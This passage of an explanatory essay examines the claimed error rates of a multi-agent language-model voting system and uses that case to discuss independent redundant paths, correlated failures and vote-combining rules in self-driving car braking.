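*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to invoices, customer-support requests and contracts. The system divides a task into small actions, gives each one to five agents that use different models, and groups the answers by meaning. If no group is large enough, it adds votes, up to 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for one small model. The 3.4 figure is the limit set by Six Sigma, a quality standard from manufacturing.

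The figure of 3.4 errors per million actions appears to be a projection. Patel and colleagues say their error rates follow from a formula for independent votes, and they don't state how many actions they tested. Confirming such a low rate would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error. The formula also gives a different figure, about 1 error per million, for 13 votes by agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. But the system usually stops at five votes, and at least four of those would be wrong in about 30 actions per million. If the wrong answers agreed, the system wouldn't take more votes.

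Shared errors make the projection much worse. Patel and colleagues derive an upper limit on the system's error:

(1 − ρ) × error with independent votes + ρ × p

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With p at 0.05, the limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the paper's analysis doesn't guarantee anything near 3.4 per million. The paper also claims that the design tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, but that figure comes from an algebra mistake. The correct maximum for 13 votes is only about 0.00005.

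Other figures look like real measurements. Agents disagreed enough to trigger more votes on 8% of the invoice actions, 12% of the support actions and 14% of the contract actions. In one support case, a three-to-two split over the severity of a security problem led to human review. Disagreement can therefore show which steps to check, even when the vote itself can't be trusted.

### Different routes to the brakes

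Cars need redundancy that doesn't rely on repeating a vote, such as a different kind of sensor or a separate system that can brake without the main one. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that duplicate parts guard against wear but not necessarily against design faults.

Two paths are more independent when they measure different things. Darkness affects a camera, which needs light, but not a radar. Their software should also be trained on different data, and one path shouldn't take its labels, tracks or estimate of the car's position from the other. The Volvo braking system that Uber had disabled met this last condition, but Cruise's fallback did not. Each path should also have its own power supply and computer, since losing a shared one would disable both.

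Even then, the same scenes may be hard for both paths. A person lying partly under a car is difficult for a camera, a lidar and a radar for different reasons, just as the 27 programs failed on the same geometry in different ways. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for shared causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their designs fail differently. An aircraft crash showed the need for this, because one kind of vibration had affected all three parts of a triple system.

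Testing can't fully replace that search. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two paths each miss 1 hazard in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 100 million. To confirm with 95% confidence that joint misses are this rare, engineers would need to test about 300 million hazards without seeing one.

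### The part that combines the paths

Something must also decide what the car does when the paths disagree. Suppose each path misses 1% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe scenes, with independent errors:

| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One path alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either of two paths detects a hazard | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both paths detect it | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
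| Brake if two of three paths detect it | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Adding a second path and requiring both to agree nearly doubles the number of missed hazards. An engineer worried mainly about false alarms, as Uber's engineers were, could therefore make the car more dangerous by adding a sensor. In Li and Hai's tests, about four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting came from setting the required number of votes by how serious each kind of mistake is, and the rest came from allowing for correlated errors.

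The combiner can itself become the single point of failure, for example by discarding information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine workers who vote directly with nine who report through three leads. Suppose five workers are right and four are wrong, with the wrong ones split evenly between two leads. The right answer wins five to four if the leads pass on their vote counts, but loses two to one if each lead passes on only its group's majority answer.

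A learned combiner can also ignore one of its inputs. VAD's plans depended far more on the car's speed than on its cameras, and a combiner trained mostly in clear weather might similarly learn to ignore the radar. The system would then effectively depend on the camera alone. The Six Sigma Agent has a similar weakness because a single language model call picks the final answer from the winning group. If that group contains similar sentences with right and wrong figures, an error in this call can produce a wrong answer despite the vote.

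MAKER's combiner is safer because it only counts matching answers, and engineers can test such a program thoroughly. Knight and Leveson describe equally simple combiners. In the Airbus A310, two programs calculate how to move the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their results differ too much for too long. The crew can still fly and land safely without the system. On a Swedish railway, the signals turn red when two programs disagree.

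A car has no response as safe as a red signal, because braking hard or stopping in a live lane can itself cause a crash. Engineers can still keep the main software from blocking the backup by letting the backup apply the brakes directly and making the brakes follow the stronger of the two commands. No learned module then has to choose between the commands, but the backup needs a low rate of false alarms because nothing can overrule it.
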